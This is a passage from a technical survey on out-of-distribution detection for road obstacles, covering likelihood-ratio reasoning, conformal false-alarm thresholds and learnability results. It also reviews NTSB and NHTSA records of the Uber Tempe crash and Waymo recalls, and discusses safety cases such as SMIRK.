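The best tests also have a 5% false alarm rate. For N(3, 1) and N(0.5, 1), the best test flags only values above 1.64, because low values are more typical of known objects. For N(0, 0.01), it flags only values within 0.06 of the mean, because these unknown objects cluster around it far more tightly than known objects do.

When the unknown objects' feature values follow N(0.5, 1), the feature itself is inadequate, since even the best possible score would miss 87% of the objects. When the values follow N(0, 0.01), the feature could reveal almost half of the objects, but a distance score finds none because it treats values closest to the average as the safest.

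### What a distance score assumes

A detector built from known data alone has only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, p(x | known). Flagging values where this density is low gives the same decisions as a likelihood-ratio test with a constant numerator. Using density as a score therefore implicitly assumes that unknown objects are spread evenly over all possible feature values. PixOOD makes a similar assumption explicit by using a very broad Gaussian for unknown patches, whereas in Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors the assumption is unstated.

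"Spread evenly" also depends on how the developer measures the feature. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a change of coordinates alters the density but not the likelihood ratio. Suppose x is the logarithm of a patch's brightness. Patches at −1.5 and 1.5 then have the same density under N(0, 1). If the developer records the brightness itself, the darker patch has 20 times the density of the brighter one. The likelihood ratio for each patch stays the same because its numerator and denominator change by the same factor.

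A more accurate model of the known data can be a worse detector. In an example by Li and colleagues, known features follow N(0, 1), unknown ones follow N(2, 1), and the detector uses the density of N(μ, 1) as its model of the known data. With μ = 0, the model fits the known data exactly and the AUROC is 86%. Moving μ far to the left makes the fit much worse but raises the AUROC to 92%, because the detector then flags only high values, as a likelihood-ratio test would. To choose such a μ, the developer has to know that the unknown features lie to the right.

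The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to the features of a network trained on ImageNet, with one component per class. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with a spherical one, the mixture fitted the known images less and less well but detected unknown images better at every step. Developers who choose between density models by how well they fit the known data may therefore choose the worse detector.

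Density also depends on how common each kind of known object is. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If a model learns the frequency of each breed, a typical dog looks 100 times more unusual than a typical cat, even though both are known. A street detector that learns how common each type of vehicle is could likewise give an ordinary refuse lorry too high an OOD score.

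### Setting the false-alarm rate from known data

Known data can still settle one of the two error rates. The developer sets aside n known images that the detector has not learned from and computes their scores. To limit the false-alarm rate to α, the developer sets the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 199 images and an α of 5%, k is 190. A new known image, drawn in the same way as the others, is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top 10, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. This is the basic idea of conformal prediction. Taking the 95% quantile of a large sample gives nearly the same threshold, but the conformal rule also holds exactly for small samples.

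The false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the feature distribution or the quality of the detector. A detector that outputs random numbers would also have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would miss 95% of unknown objects.

The guarantee holds only if the images set aside are drawn in the same way as the new ones. Two hundred consecutive frames from one drive show much the same street, so they don't represent the next drive. The guarantee also fails in fog if the images set aside were all clear. The 5% is an average over possible sets of such images, so the rate for one particular set may be somewhat higher or lower.

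For a vehicle, the developer would want the guarantee to cover whole images, and could do this by using the highest patch score in each obstacle-free image as that image's score. At ten images per second, a 5% false-alarm rate would still mean a false alarm every two seconds on average. A rate of one in 10,000 images would mean a false alarm about every 17 minutes, but the developer would need at least 9,999 obstacle-free images to set that threshold, because with fewer images k would be larger than n.

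Images of known objects cannot determine the miss rate, however many there are. In the table, the threshold of 1.96 misses 15% of unknown objects distributed as N(3, 1) and 92% of those distributed as N(0.5, 1), although the known data and the false-alarm rate are the same. Estimating the miss rate requires examples of unknown objects, and the estimate applies only to objects like those examples.

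### What a detector can learn without unknown objects

More known data would let a developer estimate p(x | known) more accurately, but that may not be enough to find the best test. Suppose the unknown objects follow either N(3, 1) or N(−3, 1). The best test flags high values in the first case and low values in the second. The training data are identical in both cases, so a learning algorithm that receives only known data must produce the same detector for both. A detector that flags both high and low values catches 85% of the unknown objects in either case, compared with 91% for the best test, and more known data would not close that gap.

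Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study such limits with PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory, which asks whether an algorithm with enough training examples will, with high probability, come close to the best achievable result. They derive a condition that must hold for OOD detection to be learnable and use it to prove that detection is impossible to learn in several scenarios. They add that some conditions of these impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they offer theoretical support for several existing methods.

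Such conditions would change the result in the example above. If known features always stayed between −2 and 2, and unknown ones always lay below −3 or above 3, the learner could flag both sides without error. It would no longer need to know which side the unknown objects lie on.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, by Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), reaches more optimistic conclusions. Uniform learnability requires a single number of training examples to be enough for every case, while non-uniform learnability allows the number to depend on the case. Garov and Chaudhuri show that several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement, and they give a learning algorithm for every learnable case.

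Suppose a nearest-neighbour detector flags anything further than a distance r from its stored examples, and there is always some gap between known and unknown features. As the examples fill in the known region, the developer can make r smaller without adding false alarms. Eventually r will be smaller than any particular gap, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every possible gap. A developer who doesn't know the size of the gap therefore can't tell whether the detector has enough examples.

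Whether a gap exists also depends on the features. If a network gives an image patch showing a pallet on the road the same feature vector as a patch showing bare asphalt, no score computed from that vector can separate them, even though people can easily tell them apart.

### When new objects get familiar features

Li and colleagues argue that networks trained to separate known classes are prone to this problem, because they learn features that distinguish those classes from one another but not necessarily from everything else. They trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7%, close to chance. Training did little to teach the network the difference between a cat and a dog, because fur and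 four legs were enough to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck.

Li and colleagues measured the problem in larger networks, using four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unknown images. For each combination of network and set, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from unknown images, which a real detector would not have. On the harder sets, even the oracle failed to separate known from unknown images completely, and Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible.

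The word "irreducible" is too strong for a linear classifier, which can only divide the feature space with a flat boundary. If known features follow N(0, 1) and unknown ones N(0, 81), a linear score gives an AUROC of 50%, while the distance from the mean gives 93%. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores have curved boundaries, so they could in principle beat the oracle. In the experiments the detectors consistently did worse than the oracle, which suggests that it is a useful benchmark, though not a strict limit.

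Much of the detectors' remaining error came from irrelevant features. Suppose 1,000 independent features each have a variance of 1, and unknown objects differ from known ones only by a shift of 3 in one feature. With that feature alone, the distance from the mean gives an AUROC of 97%. With all 1,000, the AUROC falls to about 56%, because random variation in the other 999 affects the distance more than the shift does.

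Li and colleagues selected the most useful directions for Mahalanobis distance using both known and unknown images, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for one set of unknown images made the detection of two other sets worse. A developer who tunes a detector on pallets may therefore make it worse at detecting animals. In tests by Janiak and colleagues, directions with very little variance carried most of the signal in one network, which also suggests that there is no single set of directions to keep.

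Class scores can also mislead, because a network can be unsure about a known object or confident about an unknown one. This affects methods such as clustering low-scoring pixels. ImageNet photographs of several known objects produced high uncertainty, and uncertainty scores barely separated them from unknown images (AUROC around 60%). Photographs of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet class, produced the same confidence as known images. On a road, the equivalent errors would be a false alarm where a cyclist overlaps a parked car and a missed obstacle where a striped barrier closely resembles a fence.

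### Larger networks and outlier training

The argument about training incentives applies less directly to PROWL and PixOOD, which use features from DINOv2. DINOv2 was trained to represent a huge variety of objects, which encouraged distinct features for pallets far more than training a three-class network would.

Li and colleagues tested DINOv2. On ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of photographs from classes outside the 1,000 known ones, the oracle's error with the largest DINOv2 network was still above 5%, but this was a substantial improvement over smaller networks. A detector that used the highest class score and was set to accept 95% of known images also accepted 80% of the unknown images with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 45% with the largest DINOv2.

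Part of such gains may come from training on similar images. Li and colleagues found a sudden improvement for networks whose earlier training included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD photographs were taken. This overlap makes the benchmark easier than it appears, but similar overlap may help an obstacle detector, because a pallet need not be new to the foundation model.

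DINOv2 seems to give most road obstacles features that differ from the road's. Otherwise PixOOD, which depends on those features, could not have reached an AUPRC of 89% on RoadObstacle21. Overlapping features are therefore a serious objection to detectors built on a network trained on only 19 classes, but a weaker one to detectors built on large pretrained networks. Irrelevant features remain a problem for both, because choosing the relevant ones requires information about the unknown objects.

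Training on examples of unknown objects supplies some of this information. Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a set of outlier images, and it became better at detecting most other sets of unknown images. It did not improve on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. The same training cut accuracy on known classes by more than 10% when the images came from other sources or had blur, noise and similar defects.

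They also tried giving the network an extra class for unknown objects. The known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the extra class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but it had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes than like cups. On roads, training with outliers has worked much better than this small experiment suggests, as RbA's results on RoadObstacle21 show. However, the obstacles in that dataset may resemble the training outliers.

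Combining several networks into an ensemble doesn't remove the difficulty either. Ensembles treat disagreement between their networks as a sign of unfamiliar input. In a test with a related method, detection got worse as the amount of known data grew, because more data reduced disagreement about all inputs, including unknown ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. For obstacles, this runs into the problem the paper describes, because the estimate requires a distribution of unknown objects, which nobody has. Developers therefore have to assume one, but they can make the assumption explicit, as PixOOD does, and test how much the results depend on it.

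### Flagging mistakes instead of unfamiliar inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor, a component that checks a model's predictions while the system is running, should reject wrong predictions rather than inputs that differ from the training data. Such a difference is then relevant only as a clue that the prediction may be wrong.

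Detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and detecting wrong predictions are different goals, partly because a model may classify an unfamiliar input correctly. A perfect OOD detector would then reject a good prediction. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. At a brightness factor of 2, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all of these images as OOD would discard about four correct predictions for every mistake. At a factor of 4, accuracy was 37.9%, and rejecting everything would make more sense. There is no obvious point between the two factors at which the images become OOD.

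A model may also be wrong about a familiar input. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic sign that the model failed to learn, even though the training data contained plenty of similar images, because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The sign's distance score would be low, so the monitor would accept the mistake.

Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters in 54 scenarios, pairing 27 sets of OOD images with two types of network. One third of the sets contained new classes, one third had changes such as blur, and one third were adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly to cause an error. They used the correct labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector. In the scenarios with new classes, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors, and all the errors it missed were misclassified images of known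 classes.

That percentage depends heavily on the proportion of unknown images. If a test contains equally many known and unknown images, and the model misclassifies 7.5% of the known ones, a perfect detector catches 1 / (1 + 0.075), or 93%, of all errors. If only about one image in a thousand is unknown and the model misclassifies 5% of the rest, the detector catches about 2%. On the road, where unknown objects are rare, even a perfect obstacle detector would leave most of the perception model's errors undetected. It would still catch every unknown obstacle, as intended, but another monitor would have to check for missed pedestrians.

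A model can never label an unknown object correctly, so a perfect OOD detector rejects no good predictions when it flags new classes. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector and found a precision of 100% for new classes. The objection about rejecting good predictions does apply to known objects that look unfamiliar, such as a car in fog or an oddly shaped van. A distance score can flag these even when the model classifies them correctly, and real detectors, unlike the simulated one, can't distinguish them from unknown objects in advance.

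Catching errors isn't quite the right goal for obstacles either, because some errors don't need a warning. If a model labels a pallet "car", the vehicle brakes anyway, and if it labels a bush beside the road "tree", the mistake is harmless. And when an object detector draws no box around the pallet, a monitor has no prediction to reject. The experiments by Guérin and colleagues don't cover this case because they used classifiers, which always give an answer.

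They ran six real monitors in all 54 scenarios and ranked them twice, once by how well each detected OOD images and once by how well it detected errors. The two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which rejects features outside the range of values seen in training, had the highest recall of errors but did not stand out in the OOD ranking. A developer who picked the winner of an OOD benchmark might therefore not get the monitor that catches the most errors.

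Removing misclassified training images before building the monitor also helped a little. A simple version of Outside-the-Box then caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no change in precision. The removed images were often outliers, and including them had widened the range the monitor accepted. A method that stores road patches could do the same by leaving out every patch that the segmentation model labels incorrectly. This would also remove some mislabelled or overlooked objects from the store.

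### Foundation models as monitors

Keser and colleagues partly answer both criticisms. They tested whether features from foundation models, combined with simple density estimates, could detect unfamiliar driving images and predict where a perception model would perform badly. Their whole-image monitor needs no access to the perception model.

They compared four foundation models: CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions. For each, they modelled the known data in five ways, using the two average similarities, the Gaussian mixture and the normalising flow described earlier, and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the known features. The known images came mainly from Cityscapes. The OOD images had new objects, new conditions such as fog and rain, or both.

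The next table shows FPR95 with normalising flows. As in the Mahalanobis++ experiments, FPR95 here is the share of unknown images that the monitor accepts as known, so it can't be compared with the FPR95 of the road benchmarks.

| Features | Lost and Found | Inserted objects | Dense synthetic fog | Real rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 16% | 2% | 0% | 35% |
| CLIP | 37% | 43% | 21% | 22% |
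| DINO | 59% | 65% | 9% | 58% |
| DINOv2 | 46% | 69% | 54% | 58% |
| ImageNet classifier | 44% | 53% | 35% | – |

Grounding DINO and the ImageNet classifier in the last row have the same architecture, so the gap between them must come largely from their training. This supports Li and colleagues' view that training on many classes helps. Grounding DINO learned from large collections of labelled boxes and phrases, while DINO and DINOv2, which used no labels, did worse, so the comparison doesn't show that learning without labels is the remedy. A nearest-neighbour detector with features from a Cityscapes segmentation network accepted 78% of the Lost and Found images.

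DINOv2's poor results in fog may be an advantage for PROWL. If fog hardly changes an image's features, a monitor for bad weather will miss it, but an obstacle detector will raise fewer false alarms. DINOv2's training data also included Cityscapes and the real adverse-weather images, which may have made both look familiar. Its 69% on inserted objects is less reassuring, though a single vector for the whole image is poorly suited to finding one object. The 420-pixel pallet from the earlier example would cover 0.02% of a Cityscapes-sized image.

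The monitor may also be responding to something other than the objects. The Lost and Found images come from different drives than the Cityscapes ones, so the streets may raise the score. Running the monitor on obstacle-free frames from the Lost and Found drives would show by how much. The images with inserted objects avoid this problem because their backgrounds come from Cityscapes, but a generative model painted the objects in, and the monitor could be responding to traces the model left. With Grounding DINO, the similarity to the mean feature accepted 82% of these images and the normalising flow only 2%. Because the gap is so large, it is worth checking what the flow responded to.

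Most combinations flagged almost all the unknown images, both in SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle set and on Indian streets. Keser and colleagues expected this because both the objects and the surroundings were new. But a monitor that flags nearly every Indian street would presumably also flag streets without obstacles, so a driver there couldn't use its alarms to tell whether there was an obstacle.

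To test whether the score predicts errors, Keser and colleagues ran three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on the Indian images. They then kept only the images most similar to the Cityscapes training data, according to Grounding DINO and the normalising flow, and measured mean IoU again:

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
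| Most similar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Most similar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Most similar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

The IoU rises at every step for all three networks. Unfamiliarity is therefore a usable sign of errors here, as Guérin and colleagues would require, even though the monitor has no information about the network it checks. In this experiment, Keser and colleagues did not compare this monitor with one designed to detect errors, such as one based on the segmentation network's own confidence, so a better sign may exist.

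The clue is also fairly weak, since removing three quarters of the images raises ResNet-50's mean IoU by only about six points. If mean IoU were a simple average over images, the removed images would have scored about 42%, compared with 49% for those that remained. IoU on the ordinary classes is also a poor measure of how well a network handles unknown obstacles, because the network can get an excellent score for road, cars and buildings in an image where it labels a pallet "road".

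Keser and colleagues assumed, as they acknowledge, that a perfect backup took over for each removed image. If that backup were a human driver who had to take over for three out of four images, the human would in effect be driving the car.

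## What crash reports and recalls show

Two US agencies publish records that give some idea of how often unfamiliar objects cause trouble in ordinary traffic, which benchmarks and proofs can't show. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) independently investigates selected crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, publishes the recall reports that manufacturers must file.

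A vehicle that meets an obstacle can fail in three ways. In a missed detection, the system never registers the object. In an unstable classification, it registers the object but keeps changing the label. In a poor response, it recognises the hazard but the vehicle takes the wrong action. A better OOD detector could prevent some missed detections and might help with unstable classification, but it can't correct a poor response.

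### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, and the operator who was supposed to supervise it was looking down towards her phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of the labels that the software gave the woman:

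| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the same two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
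| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and usually assumed the object was standing still. When the label stayed the same for a moment, it predicted the woman would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

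The label "other" meant an unknown object, which is what an OOD detector reports. But Uber's software gave such objects no direction of travel and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Even a perfect OOD detector would therefore have helped little here. An OOD score that fluctuates around its threshold could also cause the same instability. With PROWL's default threshold of 0.55, scores of 0.53, 0.57 and 0.54 in three successive images would switch the flag on and off again. A planner that discarded the object's earlier positions at every switch couldn't predict the object's path.

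The car had enough time to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up at no more than 5 m/s³, so the car took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Under these limits it needed about 42 metres to stop. Judging by the recorded speeds, it was nearly 50 metres away when the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. When the software finally predicted a collision, only about 22 metres remained.

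Even then the car did not brake, because the software suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. It couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. If it had braked immediately, with the faster build-up of braking force that Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been just under 40 km/h.

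The NTSB's evidence suggests that Uber's software kept changing its classification of the woman and then responded poorly. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere, and to brake even when braking can only make a collision less severe. It also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 88 metres away and prevented the collision. However, Uber was testing its own software on a crash it had already studied.

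Radar and lidar detected the woman long before she appeared in the camera footage. She became visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 40 metres away. A detector that relied on that camera alone might have detected her too late for the car to stop.

### Gates, chains and a utility pole

The recall most relevant to unknown obstacles involved robotaxis hitting barriers. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after 22 reports of collisions or possible traffic violations, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. A year later, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions with gates and chains that NHTSA had asked about and nine more with similar barriers, all between December 2022 and December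 2024 and none causing injuries.

Waymo attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to the way the software responded. It is unclear from this wording whether the cars missed the barriers, misclassified them or handled them badly. The remedy was a software update. Waymo said the update made such collisions much less likely but did not otherwise describe it.

A chain is hard for a camera to detect. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a chain 3 centimetres thick is only 3 pixels high at 20 metres. A DINOv2 patch is 14 pixels high, so most of any patch that contains the chain shows the road behind it. The patch's features may then be close enough to those of asphalt to match the road prototype.

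Some collisions with gates had little to do with unfamiliarity. Platform Aeronaut republishes crash reports that companies file with NHTSA, including two from Scottsdale, Arizona, in August 2024. In *Report 30270-8357*, the car slowed and steered left for a closing gate, which still touched one of its sensors. The car had evidently detected the gate but responded poorly. In *Report 30270-8602*, an open gate began to close as the car approached and struck its passenger-side doors. Here the car may have had to predict the gate's movement as well as detect the gate.

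NHTSA closed its Waymo investigation in July 2025. According to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, the agency had found 367 reports, including 109 that involved crashes and one that involved an injury. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) quotes NHTSA's earlier statement that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects". An object that is obvious to a driver can still be missing from a class list. The 19 Cityscapes classes include fences, which a gate may resemble, but nothing like a chain.

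The same investigation covered a collision on 21 May 2024, when an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit an ordinary wooden utility pole. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) that such a collision could occur if the perception system gave a pole "a low damage score" and three other conditions held. One was that the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.

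The term "damage score" suggests an estimate of how harmful a collision would be, but Waymo neither defined it nor published its value. According to the filing, the car had detected the pole. The problem was closer to a poor response, because the software treated a solid object as something the car could hit without much damage. "Pole" is a Cityscapes class, so a prototype detector that worked correctly would have matched this pole to that class and not flagged it as unknown. Waymo updated the software and added the missing road edges to its maps.

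### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 64 km/h. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that the car detected water it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026), this happened in San Antonio, where floodwater from Salado Creek swept the car away and crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water in the city on 4 April.

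The filing suggests that the car responded poorly, because it had detected the water and should have stopped. An OOD score would not have solved the problem, since a puddle and a deep flood can look equally unlike dry asphalt. The depth check in the SAM 2 method might discard the water as a flat surface.

Waymo's immediate fix used weather-related controls and map changes, rather than detection, to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

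### Cones and closed lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, it blames a failure to recognise the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, so a poor response may also have contributed there.

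These cases are difficult for any method that scores objects one at a time. If a developer adds cones to the class list, every cone will match a prototype, but the car can still fail to recognise that a row of cones means a closed lane. Leaving cones off the list would make the method flag them, but it would flag a harmless cone on the verge in the same way.

Waymo's remedy helped its cars recognise construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. All the affected vehicles had the new software by 29 June. But in November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three cars had entered an active closure near Burlingame and another had tried to pass police vehicles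 that were slowing traffic. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, the company's new recall lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on another remedy.

A second recall in November, like the Tempe crash, involved a problem that better recognition in individual images would not fix. In May, an officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that something then temporarily hid the officer from the car, and a collision followed. The car seems to have lost the instruction when it could no longer detect the officer, much as Uber's software in Tempe had discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions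 when her label changed.

### School buses and a mistaken backup

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo says one of its cars slowed to 8 km/h for such a bus in September 2025 but drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm. Again, the car responded to the hazard but handled it badly. Waymo updated its software, but The Straits Times reports that most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after that update.

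A later case tests Keser and colleagues' assumption that a perfect backup takes over in doubtful situations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary information on an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to Land Line's report on the investigation, a remote human assistant answered "No" to a query about the bus, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

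### Where an unknown-object flag might have helped

| Case | Failure that the documents support | Likely benefit of a flag for unknown objects |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Unstable classification, then poor response | Small, unless the planner also tracked flagged objects |
| Gates and chains | Unclear, at least one poor response | Possibly large where the car missed a barrier |
| Utility pole | Poor response | None if the pole matched a known class |
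| Flooded road | Poor response | Small, since the car had detected the water |
| Construction zones | Failure of recognition, perhaps also poor response | Small, since a flag can't indicate that a lane is closed |
| School bus in September 2025 | Poor response | None |

Only the cases involving gates and chains give good reason to use the detectors described so far, and even that evidence is ambiguous. Uber's earlier record also offers little support for them. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the test car. Only one involved an unusual obstacle, a bent bollard that stuck out into the lane.

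These cases can't be turned into a percentage, however. Regulators act on crashes and traffic violations, so hazards that lead to either are more likely to appear than cargo that a car narrowly misses. The examples also come from US roads, so they aren't evidence about trains or ships.

### What the records leave out

To calculate a miss rate, we would need to know how many obstacles the cars detected as well as how many they hit. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* says Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles (160 million kilometres) by July 2025. Sixteen collisions with gates and similar barriers work out to roughly one per 10 million kilometres, but nobody has published how many barriers the cars encountered. If they encountered 1,600, they hit 1%, and if they encountered 160,000, they hit 0.01%.

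The count of failures may be too low as well. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation because of a single media report and thought other incidents were likely. If a car fails to detect an object on the road but happens not to hit it, there may be no report.

Manufacturers also write the recall filings themselves and disclose little about the software. In the four Waymo filings on barriers, the pole, the flood and construction zones, the field for the cause is blank or marked "not reported". Waymo mentions only one internal score in them, the "low damage score", and does not identify the detection method, so readers cannot tell whether these cars used a prototype or distance score.

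The comparison is further limited because Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. If a car avoids a pallet, the lidar may have detected it while the camera software missed it, and the public record would not show this. A camera-only system could perform much worse on the same roads.

The Tempe report is far more detailed because Uber gave the NTSB its recorded data, which investigators used to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. Such investigations are rare. In April 2026, the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed only two in progress, and neither involves an unfamiliar object. One concerns the school bus in Austin, and the other concerns a child struck by a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California.

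## From test results to a safety claim

Before a vehicle enters service, its developer has to argue that failures like those in crash reports will be rare enough. Developers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case starts from the hazards, the ways the system could cause harm. For each hazard, the developer writes a requirement, collects evidence that the system meets it, and specifies what the vehicle does when a detector flags something.

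### An emergency brake with an OOD detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that stops for pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. The paper identifies two hazards. SMIRK might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake hard when there is no pedestrian (ghost braking). Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

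The researchers then wrote measurable requirements. SMIRK may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and within 80 metres it may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images. Its OOD detector must also reject input that does not resemble the training data.

SMIRK first uses radar to find an object that the car would hit within four seconds. An object detector then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. If it does, an autoencoder tries to rebuild the image, and a large error marks the image as OOD. SMIRK brakes only if the object detector finds a pedestrian, the image is not marked as OOD, and the detection passes some simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground.

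A flag in SMIRK therefore cancels braking, while a flag for an unknown obstacle would normally trigger it. If SMIRK's OOD detector wrongly flags a pedestrian in an unusual costume, the car doesn't brake for that pedestrian, whereas a false alarm from PROWL may make the car brake unnecessarily. A developer can judge a detector's error rates only after deciding what a flag will do.

SMIRK brakes only for pedestrians, so it would not brake for a pallet. Borg and colleagues assume that the car has other systems for other obstacles.

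The researchers' evidence covers only rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The OOD objects were five geometric shapes, such as cones and cubes, and the researchers set the OOD threshold using outliers in their validation data. The detector was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. Even this small case required 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

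### Braking, slowing down or handing over

In their review of October 2025, Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding how to respond to a flag while writing the requirements, because the response affects the design of the whole system. A flag might alert a human operator or switch the vehicle to a safer mode with reduced performance. It might also lead the developer to retrain the model and revise the safety case.

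The right response depends partly on how much time is left. If a person needs five seconds to take over, a car at 100 km/h travels 139 metres before they do. Handing over control would therefore help little with a pallet that the detector first flags at 60 metres, though it may work for fog that thickens over several minutes. Even with enough time, the person can make a mistake, as the remote assistant did with the school bus in Austin.

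Slowing down is a useful compromise when a detection is uncertain. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs 55 metres to stop from 100 km/h but only 14 metres from 50 km/h. A developer could therefore set a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for emergency braking. Both thresholds need supporting evidence, since a car that often slows down for shadows may cause rear-end collisions.

Hodge and colleagues also warn against treating every unfamiliar input as dangerous. Their example is a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work normally under a black ceiling, but a detector that uses the whole image may flag the black ceiling as unfamiliar. Too many such flags slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

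A requirement for "a robust OOD detector" is too vague to test. Hodge and colleagues suggest specifying a false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate, and note that a high percentage of correct results does not guarantee safety. For example, if a train encounters two obstacles a day, a detector that finds 99% of them misses one every 50 days on average.

The requirement should also include a time limit. Few of the reviewed papers report processing times, and even fewer report the worst case. An average of 0.1 seconds doesn't show that a car will meet the limit if a crowded scene sometimes takes two seconds.

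### When one component checks another

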